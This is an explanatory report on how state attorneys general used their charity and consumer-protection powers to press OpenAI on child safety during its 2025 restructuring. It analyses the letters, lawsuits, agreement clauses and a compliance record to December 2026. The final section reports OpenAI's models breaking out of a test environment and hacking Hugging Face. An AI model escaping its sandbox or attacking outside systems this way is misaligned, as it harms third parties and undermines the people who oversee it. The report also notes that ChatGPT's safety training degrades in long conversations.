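# State attorneys general and OpenAI: the pressure over child safety

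## What power state attorneys general have over OpenAI

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that had more than 700 million weekly users by late 2025. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state's people. In August and September 2025, state attorneys general warned OpenAI that they would hold it responsible if its chatbot harmed children.

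Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI than other state attorneys general because they were reviewing its plan to reorganize, which billions of dollars of investment depended on. Evelyn Brody, a legal scholar, notes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that basically every state attorney general oversees charities, a role inherited from the English crown. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, which covered the pair's September 5 warning, credits them with "unique powers to regulate nonprofits such as OpenAI," but they had those powers over OpenAI because its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California.

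### Two different powers

State attorneys general have two powers that apply to OpenAI. The first is charity supervision, which lets them make a nonprofit use its assets for its stated purpose. The second is enforcing state consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. They enforce it through injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) and civil penalties (fines).

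| | Charity supervision | Consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it against OpenAI | California and Delaware | Any state where people use ChatGPT |
| Trigger | Directors misuse the nonprofit's assets or abandon its mission | A company deceives its customers or treats them unfairly |
| Whom it protects | The nonprofit's beneficiaries | Consumers in the state |
| Remedy | A court order that blocks or undoes a transaction, or corrects the directors' conduct | Injunctions and civil penalties |
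| When the leverage ends | Most of it when the transaction closes; the rest lasts while the nonprofit controls the business | When the company stops doing business in the state, or settles |

Charity supervision gave attorneys general so much power in 2025 because of timing. In a consumer case, an attorney general has to investigate, file suit and prove the claim, and the company can keep selling its product in the meantime. A company that needs to close a transaction by a certain date cannot wait out a lawsuit as easily.

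### The legal basis in Delaware and California

The leading Delaware authority is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a state Supreme Court decision about a family foundation. The foundation's directors had sold its shares in a company, Alleghany, back to the company while personally owning Alleghany stock. The attorney general sued, arguing that the price was unfair to the charity. Because a charity has no shareholders to challenge such a deal, the court gave the attorney general that role, with both the power and the duty to ask a judge to examine a conflicted transaction that looks harmful. An attorney general who lets a transaction pass "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries," so silence from Jennings would have had legal weight.

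The same decision also limits this power. Judges step in when an action poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals or puts its assets at risk, but they will not second-guess the wisdom of its valid decisions. Approval by a committee of independent directors can also protect a deal involving a conflict of interest. The attorney general lost the Kirby case because the court found the sale fair. Jennings therefore could sue over OpenAI's plan but could not veto it, and OpenAI would probably have answered a suit by saying that its mostly independent board had approved the terms.

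Most of this work is small in scale. In April 2026 a magistrate of Delaware's Court of Chancery restated the attorney general's duty to charitable beneficiaries in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), a dispute over whether a widow could backdate her election as the sole director of a small foundation. The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Jennings therefore represents "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reminded the two officials that Delaware's attorney general may also ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses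 its powers.

The California attorney general's power comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. *Section 12598* (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The definition of a charitable corporation in *§ 12582.1* includes a similar "foreign" corporation, meaning one from another state or country, that does business or holds property in California for charitable purposes.

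The California attorney general's jurisdiction over OpenAI was open to argument. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to act. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, the coalition argued that he had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had little contact with Delaware. OpenAI's lawyers did not answer the point in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that arguments about the scope of Bonta's authority were "not profitably addressed" while the two sides were cooperating. No judge had to decide the question. In October 2025 OpenAI signed the California agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), whose preamble identifies the nonprofit as an out-of-state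 corporation under the Act.

The Act's fines are negligible for a company that investors valued at about $500 billion. California Government Code § 12591.1 sets a civil penalty of at most $10,000 for a violation with intent to deceive or defraud. The court orders matter far more, and so does the attorney general's right to recover legal fees and expert costs from the defendants.

In practice, the attorneys general's powers over charitable trusts and consumer protection overlap. Section 12598 lists California's unfair competition law, which is often used in consumer cases, among the tools for enforcing charitable trusts. In Delaware, the overlap is in staffing, since Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, handled the talks with OpenAI.

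### How OpenAI's structure changed

The founders set up OpenAI, Inc. in 2015 as a tax-exempt research nonprofit. OpenAI says it raised $137 million in cash donations, along with computing credits from cloud companies (OpenAI, 2024). In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, far more than it had raised, and it created a for-profit arm beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole organization. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

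By 2024 OpenAI wanted to drop this arrangement. Under the plan it published on December 27, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The new company, instead of the nonprofit, would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

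The attorneys general's charity powers attach to the nonprofit, and those powers reach ChatGPT only because the nonprofit controls the business that runs it. If Bonta and Jennings had allowed the first restructuring plan, they would have used their leverage once and then lost most of it. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that formed to oppose the plan, told them in April 2025 that the restructuring would undermine their ability to protect the public.

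On May 5 OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan under which the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder. It said it made the change because of what it had heard from civic leaders and its discussions with the two attorneys general's offices. The company needed to win over both offices, so this explanation is partly diplomatic. But it did back down before either attorney general had gone to court to stop the plan.

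OpenAI completed its restructuring, known as the recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit owned 26% at closing, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned 47%. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Although a 26% stake would not normally bring control, the nonprofit controls the for-profit company through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace them at any time.

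The extent of that control is disputed. The two boards have almost the same members. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. The group calls the result a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier day-to-day control, but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Both judgments seem right. The nonprofit gained a much larger direct stake, up from about 2%, but gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was a good trade without knowing the terms of the warrant and the old caps.

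### Why investors needed the deal

Investors disliked the 2019 structure because it gave them capped profit shares instead of ordinary stock. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI conceded that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds for this reason, and that the money it did raise was "conditioned on near-term structure changes." Its lawyers used this to argue for the restructuring, but Bonta could also see from it how costly a delay would be to OpenAI.

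Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) described one such condition, OpenAI's promise to investors that it would convert within two years or return their money. The spring 2025 funding round came with a tighter deadline. Fortune (2025) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of the year.

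An attorney general could hurt OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, because a case still pending on December 31, 2025, could have cost the company $10 billion of SoftBank's investment. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. That was two months after the two attorneys general had let the deal go ahead and five days before the deadline.

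### How the two offices ran their reviews

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after press reports that OpenAI meant to convert. She wrote to the company's lawyers that her office should see the terms of any transaction before it closed. Her office then disclosed the investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's suit to stop the conversion. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Law360 covered the brief in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

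Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such action by Delaware "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025). To support Lefkon, Jennings hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis & Company. The state needed the analysts because she wanted a fair deal for the nonprofit, in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. She also wanted to keep the nonprofit in control and to put its safety mission ahead of the for-profit company's financial interests.

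Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his inquiry took about a year and a half, which puts its start in the spring of 2024, some months before the plan became public. Little of it was visible to the public. CalMatters (2025) described a letter of December 6, 2024, in which his deputy Christopher Lamerdin asked what OpenAI's assets were worth and how it planned to transfer them. He cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose."

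The advocacy group Public Citizen pointed to the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Under that model, OpenAI would have had to pay an independent charity to free itself from nonprofit control. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit itself was not converting, and that the health-care cases rested on statutes that did not apply to it. Musk also wanted Bonta to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta's office declined in April 2025, Tong reported for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office saw no public benefit in the suit and suspected that Musk wanted the charity's assets for his own purposes.

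Both reviews ended in negotiated commitments, without a trial. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta told Fortune that he would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Consistent with the power they held, both officials agreed not to sue over the deal but did not approve it. OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes as a result of the talks.

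### One case under both powers

Suppose that ChatGPT tells a 15-year-old girl in Ohio that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, and she takes it.

Ohio's attorney general has no authority over OpenAI's nonprofit but can use consumer protection law. The office might begin with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony before any lawsuit, and ask for OpenAI's safety tests, complaint records and marketing to families. A single bad answer would be weak evidence, so the case would be much stronger if the office could prove that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers while its own tests showed similar answers. A court could then impose civil penalties and order changes to the product, such as age checks or alerts to parents, but it would have no reason to interfere with OpenAI's board.

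Under charity supervision, Bonta or Jennings could take an interest wherever the girl lived, since she belongs to "all of humanity". They would examine the directors' conduct more than the chatbot's answer, asking whether the nonprofit's directors knew that the model gave such advice and let the for-profit company release it anyway for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain reads the new structure as allowing the two officials to intervene in that situation, at least in principle. They would still have to show a court a breach of duty, and directors who had weighed the risk and misjudged it might well have a defense. A court could order the directors to act, but the girl's family would have to sue separately for compensation.

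Before October 28, 2025, Bonta and Jennings could tell OpenAI that they would not clear the recapitalization until the company dealt with the danger to teenagers, without having to prove anything first.

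## The August and September 2025 letters on children's safety

Bonta and Jennings came close to telling OpenAI this in a letter of September 5, 2025. Eleven days earlier, both had signed a broader warning from 44 attorneys general to companies that make AI chatbots. The August letter relied on consumer protection and criminal law, and its evidence was about companies other than OpenAI. The September letter went only to OpenAI and relied on the two officials' supervision of its nonprofit.

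### The August letter to the industry

Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, led the August 25 letter with two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. Their professional body, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), sent it to the companies' chief executives.

Published counts of the signers and recipients differ. The letter carries 44 signatures, from the attorneys general of 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The Los Angeles Times (2025) implied a total of 45 by referring to Bonta "and 44 other attorneys general," although he was one of the 44. The headline of the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) counts the two territories as states. Texas was the largest of the eight states that did not sign.

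The letter has 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* listed 11, omitting Microsoft and Nomi AI. The Louisiana Attorney General listed 12, omitting Character Technologies, and the Los Angeles Times also gave the number as 12. Luka makes the Replika chatbot, so the 13 addressees are 12 separate businesses.

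Most of the evidence concerned Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The attorneys general wrote that Meta had approved such role-play with children as young as eight, and that the conduct appeared to violate their states' criminal laws. Many of them had written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexualized content. Meta declined to comment on the August letter, WHYY reported, but it had recently introduced controls meant to keep its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers.

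The attorneys general also cited two lawsuits over Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies where users talk with invented characters. One followed the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. He had fallen in love with his chatbot companion, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), and the suit alleged that a sexualized chatbot had steered him toward suicide. The attorneys general described this as a case against Google, a co-defendant. The other suit alleged that after a teenager's parents limited his screen time, a chatbot told him that killing them was acceptable, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*.

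The letter names OpenAI only in its list of addressees, and none of this was evidence against the company. The first prominent case against ChatGPT over a teenager's death was filed the next day. But the letter put OpenAI on notice, which would make it harder for the company to say later that nobody had warned it.

The attorneys general told the companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent" and to "err on the side of child safety, always," but they named no product feature and set no deadline. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged in its press release that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. The attorneys general made their legal argument in one sentence, saying that companies that benefit from children's use of their products owe those children a legal obligation as consumers. They promised to use "every facet of our authority" and said they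 were acting quickly because they thought regulators had responded too slowly to social media.

### What a company would have to know

The letter closes with the warning that became its headline: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The attorneys general did not define "knowingly," which could mean quite different things for a chatbot whose users do not have to prove their age.

Meta was the easy case because its own staff had written down what a chatbot could say to a child. Skrmetti said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is different when "people running a company" adopt guidelines that authorize grooming. The letter alleged no such guidelines at OpenAI. By Skrmetti's distinction, a chatbot that breaks its maker's rules and gives a distressed teenager a harmful answer looks more like an algorithm gone astray, at least until the company learns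 that this keeps happening and does not fix it.

It is harder to establish what a company knows about a user. Suppose a girl never tells a chatbot her age but asks for help with her ninth-grade homework. If "knowingly" means knowing that this particular user is a child, the company could say it didn't, since no employee had read the conversation. But if it means knowing that children use the product and that the product sometimes harms them, almost any large chatbot company would meet that standard. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, found that roughly 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, according to the Los Angeles Times.

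The attorneys general seem to have meant the broader sense. They wrote that the companies' access to data about conversations made them the "most immediate line of defense" for children. The Pennsylvania Attorney General summarized the letter as alleging that companies know they may be exposing children to sexualized content and choose not to prevent it. The narrow sense would also reward a company for not asking about age, since it would then never learn that a user is 13. Replika answered the letter by saying that its product was only for adults and that it checked ages at sign-up. That would be a good defense under the narrow sense, which requires a company to know about a particular child, but a poor one under the broader sense if Replika knew that children often got past the check.

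California's legislature tried to settle the question with AB 1064, a bill on chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user. Bonta supported the bill in September and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The lawyers Singer, Stempson and colleagues explained in *Too Much Chatter* (2025) that until 2027, companies would have been responsible only for users they actually knew were children. After that, companies would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child before giving them access.

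Existing consumer protection law is in one respect stricter than the letter's last line, which uses the word "knowingly". An attorney general can usually get an injunction against a misleading or unfair practice without proving that the company knew of the harm. The word is therefore a better guide to which cases the officials would bring first than to which ones they could win.

### The September letter to OpenAI's board

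On August 26, the day after the industry letter, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April, and they allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. They sued in San Francisco's state court for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

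In the first week of September, Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware. Bonta said afterward that he had expressed his "extreme dismay" at the company's approach to safety, according to Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*. On September 5, the two officials wrote to OpenAI's board. They repeated the industry letter's concerns about children and added two cases, Raine's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

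The Connecticut case involved adults. A December 2025 letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website cites a news story that identifies the dead as a mother and her son, a technology executive, and describes ChatGPT's role as alleged. In September, Bonta and Jennings had press reports to rely on. The case supported their general concern that long conversations with ChatGPT could be dangerous, but only the Raine case concerned the safety of minors.

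The two officials asked OpenAI to "amplify safety" while their talks on the recapitalization continued, and they requested more information. Singer and colleagues noted that the officials also wrote that the plan "is subject to review." The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* reported this as a threat to block the restructuring unless safety improved. That goes a little beyond the officials' wording, but SoftBank's deadline was less than four months away, so they had little need to be more explicit.

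### From the mission to the restructuring

Bonta and Jennings needed an argument that connected a teenager's death to a change in corporate structure. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit humanity.
2. Humanity includes children.
3. ChatGPT's safeguards failed.
4. Safety therefore bears on whether the restructuring may go ahead.

Bonta and Jennings wrote that OpenAI's mission "includes ensuring that artificial intelligence is deployed safely," in a passage republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. This is a broad reading, because the nonprofit's mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, and ChatGPT does not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. The company's lawyers could have argued that the chatbot is a commercial product that pays for the mission and is not part of it. The broad reading is better, because OpenAI has long defended releasing its models early as a way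 of learning how to make AGI safe. It would have trouble arguing that the safety of those releases has nothing to do with the mission.

Bonta said in his statement on the letter that "humanity includes children." That alone does not settle the argument, because a product could help hundreds of millions of people, harm a few, and still benefit humanity on balance. Bonta and Jennings ruled out this trade-off by putting adequate safety measures before benefits, an order that the mission statement does not contain. Bonta went further and said that "one child harmed is one too many," a standard that no product so widely used could meet. It would be enough to argue that directors of a charity for humanity's benefit must take reasonable steps against dangers to children that they know about.

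The officials wrote of the deaths, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." The evidence for this is mixed. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT suggested "again and again" that Raine contact a help line, but he was able to get around its safeguards. The best evidence came from OpenAI, which told Ars Technica that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." Heavy users, who have the longest conversations, therefore had the weakest protection. OpenAI's admission shows that it knew of a weakness that mattered for people in distress. It does not prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, which no court had yet considered, and two cases cannot show how often the safeguards fail.

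The last step is the easiest to dispute. Harm from a product normally falls under consumer protection law, or under suits for damages like the one the Raines filed. Charity supervision concerns a nonprofit's assets and its directors' conduct, and Bonta's questions to OpenAI in December 2024 had been about assets. If any harm could justify delaying any transaction, an attorney general could stop a nonprofit hospital from selling a parking lot because one of its surgeons had made a mistake. Blocking OpenAI's restructuring would also have preserved the structure it had when its safeguards failed in both cases.

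OpenAI's restructuring, however, was more like a hospital giving investors a larger say in how it is run than like the sale of a parking lot. After a series of patient deaths, an attorney general reviewing the hospital's deal would want to know who would be responsible for patient care. Safety was also part of OpenAI's charitable purpose, as Not For Private Gain had argued in the spring, and Jennings was already trying to protect safety from the for-profit company's financial interests. A known weakness in the safeguards was relevant to that effort even though it arose under the old structure, because it suggested that formal nonprofit control had not been enough.

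This reply succeeds, but it supports some demands better than others. It justifies asking who at OpenAI can delay a product for safety reasons, and whether investors can overrule them. It is a much weaker basis for demanding parental controls or a particular age check, which an attorney general would more naturally pursue under consumer protection law. OpenAI never asked a judge to rule on this distinction, and it had a strong reason to cooperate because its restructuring was at stake.

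### OpenAI's changes and Bonta's reaction

OpenAI started announcing changes before the September letter. On the day the Raines sued, it published a blog post about refining how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and making emergency services easier to reach. It also planned to give parents some insight into how their teenagers used ChatGPT, and it was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact. The company said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

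On September 2, OpenAI described its coming parental controls in more detail. Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, set rules for how the model responded, and be notified when the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. Three days later the board's chair, Bret Taylor, replied to Bonta and Jennings that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing their concerns, according to an Associated Press report carried by the trade publication SHOOTonline. By late September the company was also working on software to predict a user's age, and it agreed that standards of privacy and freedom should be different for teenagers and adults.

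OpenAI announced the parental controls before the September letter, so the letter cannot have prompted them. The Raine lawsuit is the more likely cause, although OpenAI also knew that two attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring and had just met its lawyers or were about to.

Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it. Age prediction could protect a teenager whose parents don't know about the account, if the software estimates the age correctly. OpenAI would also find it harder to claim that it had taken a user for an adult once its own system had estimated that she was 15. OpenAI did not release a separate teen version of ChatGPT until August 2026.

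Bonta's tone had changed by September 23, less than three weeks after the letter, when he told Bloomberg News that he was "encouraged," according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He had met that month with Altman and other executives, including Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products. He felt Altman was "authentically committed" to fixing the problems. He said that perfection was "impossible" but that Raine's death had been avoidable.

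OpenAI was developing software to estimate users' ages, while Bonta thought it should go further and verify them. Verification would catch more children who pose as adults, but it would require many adults to prove their age before using ChatGPT without restrictions. Bonta noted that OpenAI had a reason beyond its users' safety to make changes, because he and Jennings were still reviewing its restructuring.

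## What OpenAI promised in the October 2025 agreements, and whether it has kept its word

Bonta and Jennings let the recapitalization go ahead in return for 20 commitments, by Not For Private Gain's count. Most concern who controls OpenAI, and only one mentions young people. In paragraph 12 of its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promises that it "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI.

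Paragraph 12 doesn't name any specific measures, such as parental controls or an age check. It sets no deadline and no standard for how well a measure must work. The negotiators were more exact elsewhere in the document, which gives OpenAI one year to appoint a particular kind of director and requires 21 days' notice before certain changes.

The word "continue" offers some protection. OpenAI had launched its parental controls on September 29, four weeks before it signed, and a court might not let it simply withdraw them. But OpenAI could replace them with something weaker and still be taking "measures." A promise to take reasonable measures, with a yearly test by outside experts, would have given a judge something to enforce. It would also have lasted as well as the loose wording, whereas a list of features from October 2025 would soon have gone out of date.

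The Delaware statement has a matching commitment in its tenth paragraph, according to a clause-by-clause comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026). Jennings did not highlight it, and none of the eight commitments the Delaware Department of Justice listed when it announced the deal was about children. A teenager who uses ChatGPT therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's general safety promises.

### The general safety commitments

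Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under paragraph 8, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. If tests show that a model is dangerous, for example, they should not weigh the revenue its launch would bring in. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the company cannot amend it without the nonprofit's written approval.

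The rule excludes profit from the decision but does not specify how much weight directors must give safety. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune (2026) that because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." Directors could still decide in good faith that the benefits of a release outweighed its harms. Jennings's office, however, describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution." The for-profit company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that include long-term safety, and use it to carry out the mission. That description and the Charter requirement would help an attorney general argue that directors had neglected safety, though less directly than a mission that mentioned safety.

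The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, is supposed to apply the rule to particular models. Under paragraph 9, the for-profit company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. That power could matter for children, because a chatbot could stay below OpenAI's most serious thresholds and still give a suicidal teenager terrible advice. Those thresholds, set out in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, concern biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI research.

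Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under paragraph 10, the chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can observe every meeting of the for-profit company's board and receives the information its directors receive. The other members are less independent. The Decoder named them in 2024 as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and all three now sit on both boards. D'Angelo also runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Paragraph 8 requires them to consider only the mission when they act as committee members, which is difficult for people who also have to think about the company's growth in other meetings.

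The nonprofit holds a warrant that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises far enough, and Not For Private Gain warns that this financial motive could make the committee favor speed over caution.

### What "safety and security" covers

All of these powers depend on a term that the California agreement does not define. An update might make ChatGPT warmer and keep people talking for longer. Testers might then find that, late in a long conversation with a distressed 15-year-old, the new version suggests a help line less often than the old one did. The update would not give anyone a new way to build a weapon or break into a network.

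If this is a safety and security issue, the directors are not allowed to consider how many users the update would attract, and Kolter's committee can hold it back. If it is an ordinary product decision, the directors can weigh growth against the risk, and the 15-year-old has only paragraph 12 for protection.

OpenAI could find some support in the text for calling it a product decision. The committee's approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization," and in 2024 OpenAI described a practice in which senior managers brief the committee on evaluations of major model releases. Paragraph 11 mentions risk thresholds, which also suggests that the negotiators had dangerous capabilities in mind. And paragraph 12 would seem unnecessary if the general clauses already protected teenagers.

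The case for including the update starts with paragraph 8, which covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise." ChatGPT is that enterprise's best-known product. Kolter also takes a wide view of his job. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here" and that the committee covers the "entire swath" of safety and security issues in widely used AI. In an interview for Carnegie Mellon University, he sorted the dangers of AI into four categories, one of which includes its effects on mental health. Paragraph 12 may be there for emphasis, since lawyers often add a specific promise to a general one for that reason.

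OpenAI's own use of the word "safety" does not settle the question. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists "Youth safety" separately from "Frontier model safety, security, and accountability," but puts both under the heading "Safety."

The wider reading is the better one for the directors' duty in paragraph 8. Less than two months before the deal, Bonta and Jennings had written to the board about a suicide and a murder-suicide, neither of which involved cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would be odd if the safety clause they then negotiated did not cover the danger they had complained about. The committee's approval right is harder to interpret because it concerns "model development and deployment." An update to the model fits that description, but OpenAI would have a stronger argument that the committee has no say in whether to alert parents when their child mentions suicide, since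 that decision changes the product around the model.

Two unpublished documents probably contain a better answer: the nonprofit board's resolution of September 15, 2024, which sets out the committee's authority, and the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. OpenAI had to give Bonta a copy of the contract, so his office may already know how far that right extends.

### Oversight and enforcement

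The California agreement also gives Bonta's office regular access to OpenAI. Senior executives of the for-profit company must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Before each meeting, OpenAI must help set an agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission."

The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto the change, so to stop it he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court within those 21 days. OpenAI must also notify him before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, but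 it does not have to notify him before switching off parental controls.

Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement lists no fines or other penalties, so an attorney general would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. That should be simple enough if OpenAI failed to submit a report, but harder for paragraph 12, because the judge would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

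Bonta's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If it had misled him, he could argue that he was free to challenge the recapitalization. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, noted in October 2025 that both officials had kept the right to go to court if OpenAI failed to meet their conditions. But a judge would hesitate to unwind the whole recapitalization because so many investors have relied on it, including those who put another $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026.

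Some of the standard clauses at the end of the document matter more than they seem to. Under paragraph 25, no other understanding on the same subject binds either side, "oral or otherwise." Altman may have been as committed to fixing ChatGPT's problems as Bonta believed when they met in September, but his assurances would not count as terms of the deal. Under paragraph 27, the agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing, which favors the public because Bonta's successors will be able to enforce it. Under paragraph 23, the agreement has no effect on any other litigation, so Bonta gave up none of his power to sue OpenAI under consumer protection law.

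### The record to December 2026

Outsiders can check only some of these promises.

| Promise | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | 8 | 6 | The rule is in force; critics doubt that directors follow it |
| Committee can halt releases | 11 | 9 | Two formal requests for delay |
| Measures to reduce risks to teens and others | 12 | 10 | New measures; critics dispute their quality |
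| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | 13 | 11 | No sign of oversight staff by September 2026 |
| Second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | 14 | 12 | Appointed on September 9, 2026 |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 | No sign of one by early December 2026 |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | 18 | 16 | No public details |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 | No known change that required notice |

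The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee's questions had held up a release on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The public therefore cannot tell whether a risk to teenagers has ever delayed a model.

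Two months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. That suspicion is fair, but the engineers may have misjudged the danger without thinking about money. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release is of little use when a model does damage during testing, so it needs to hear about problems at that stage.

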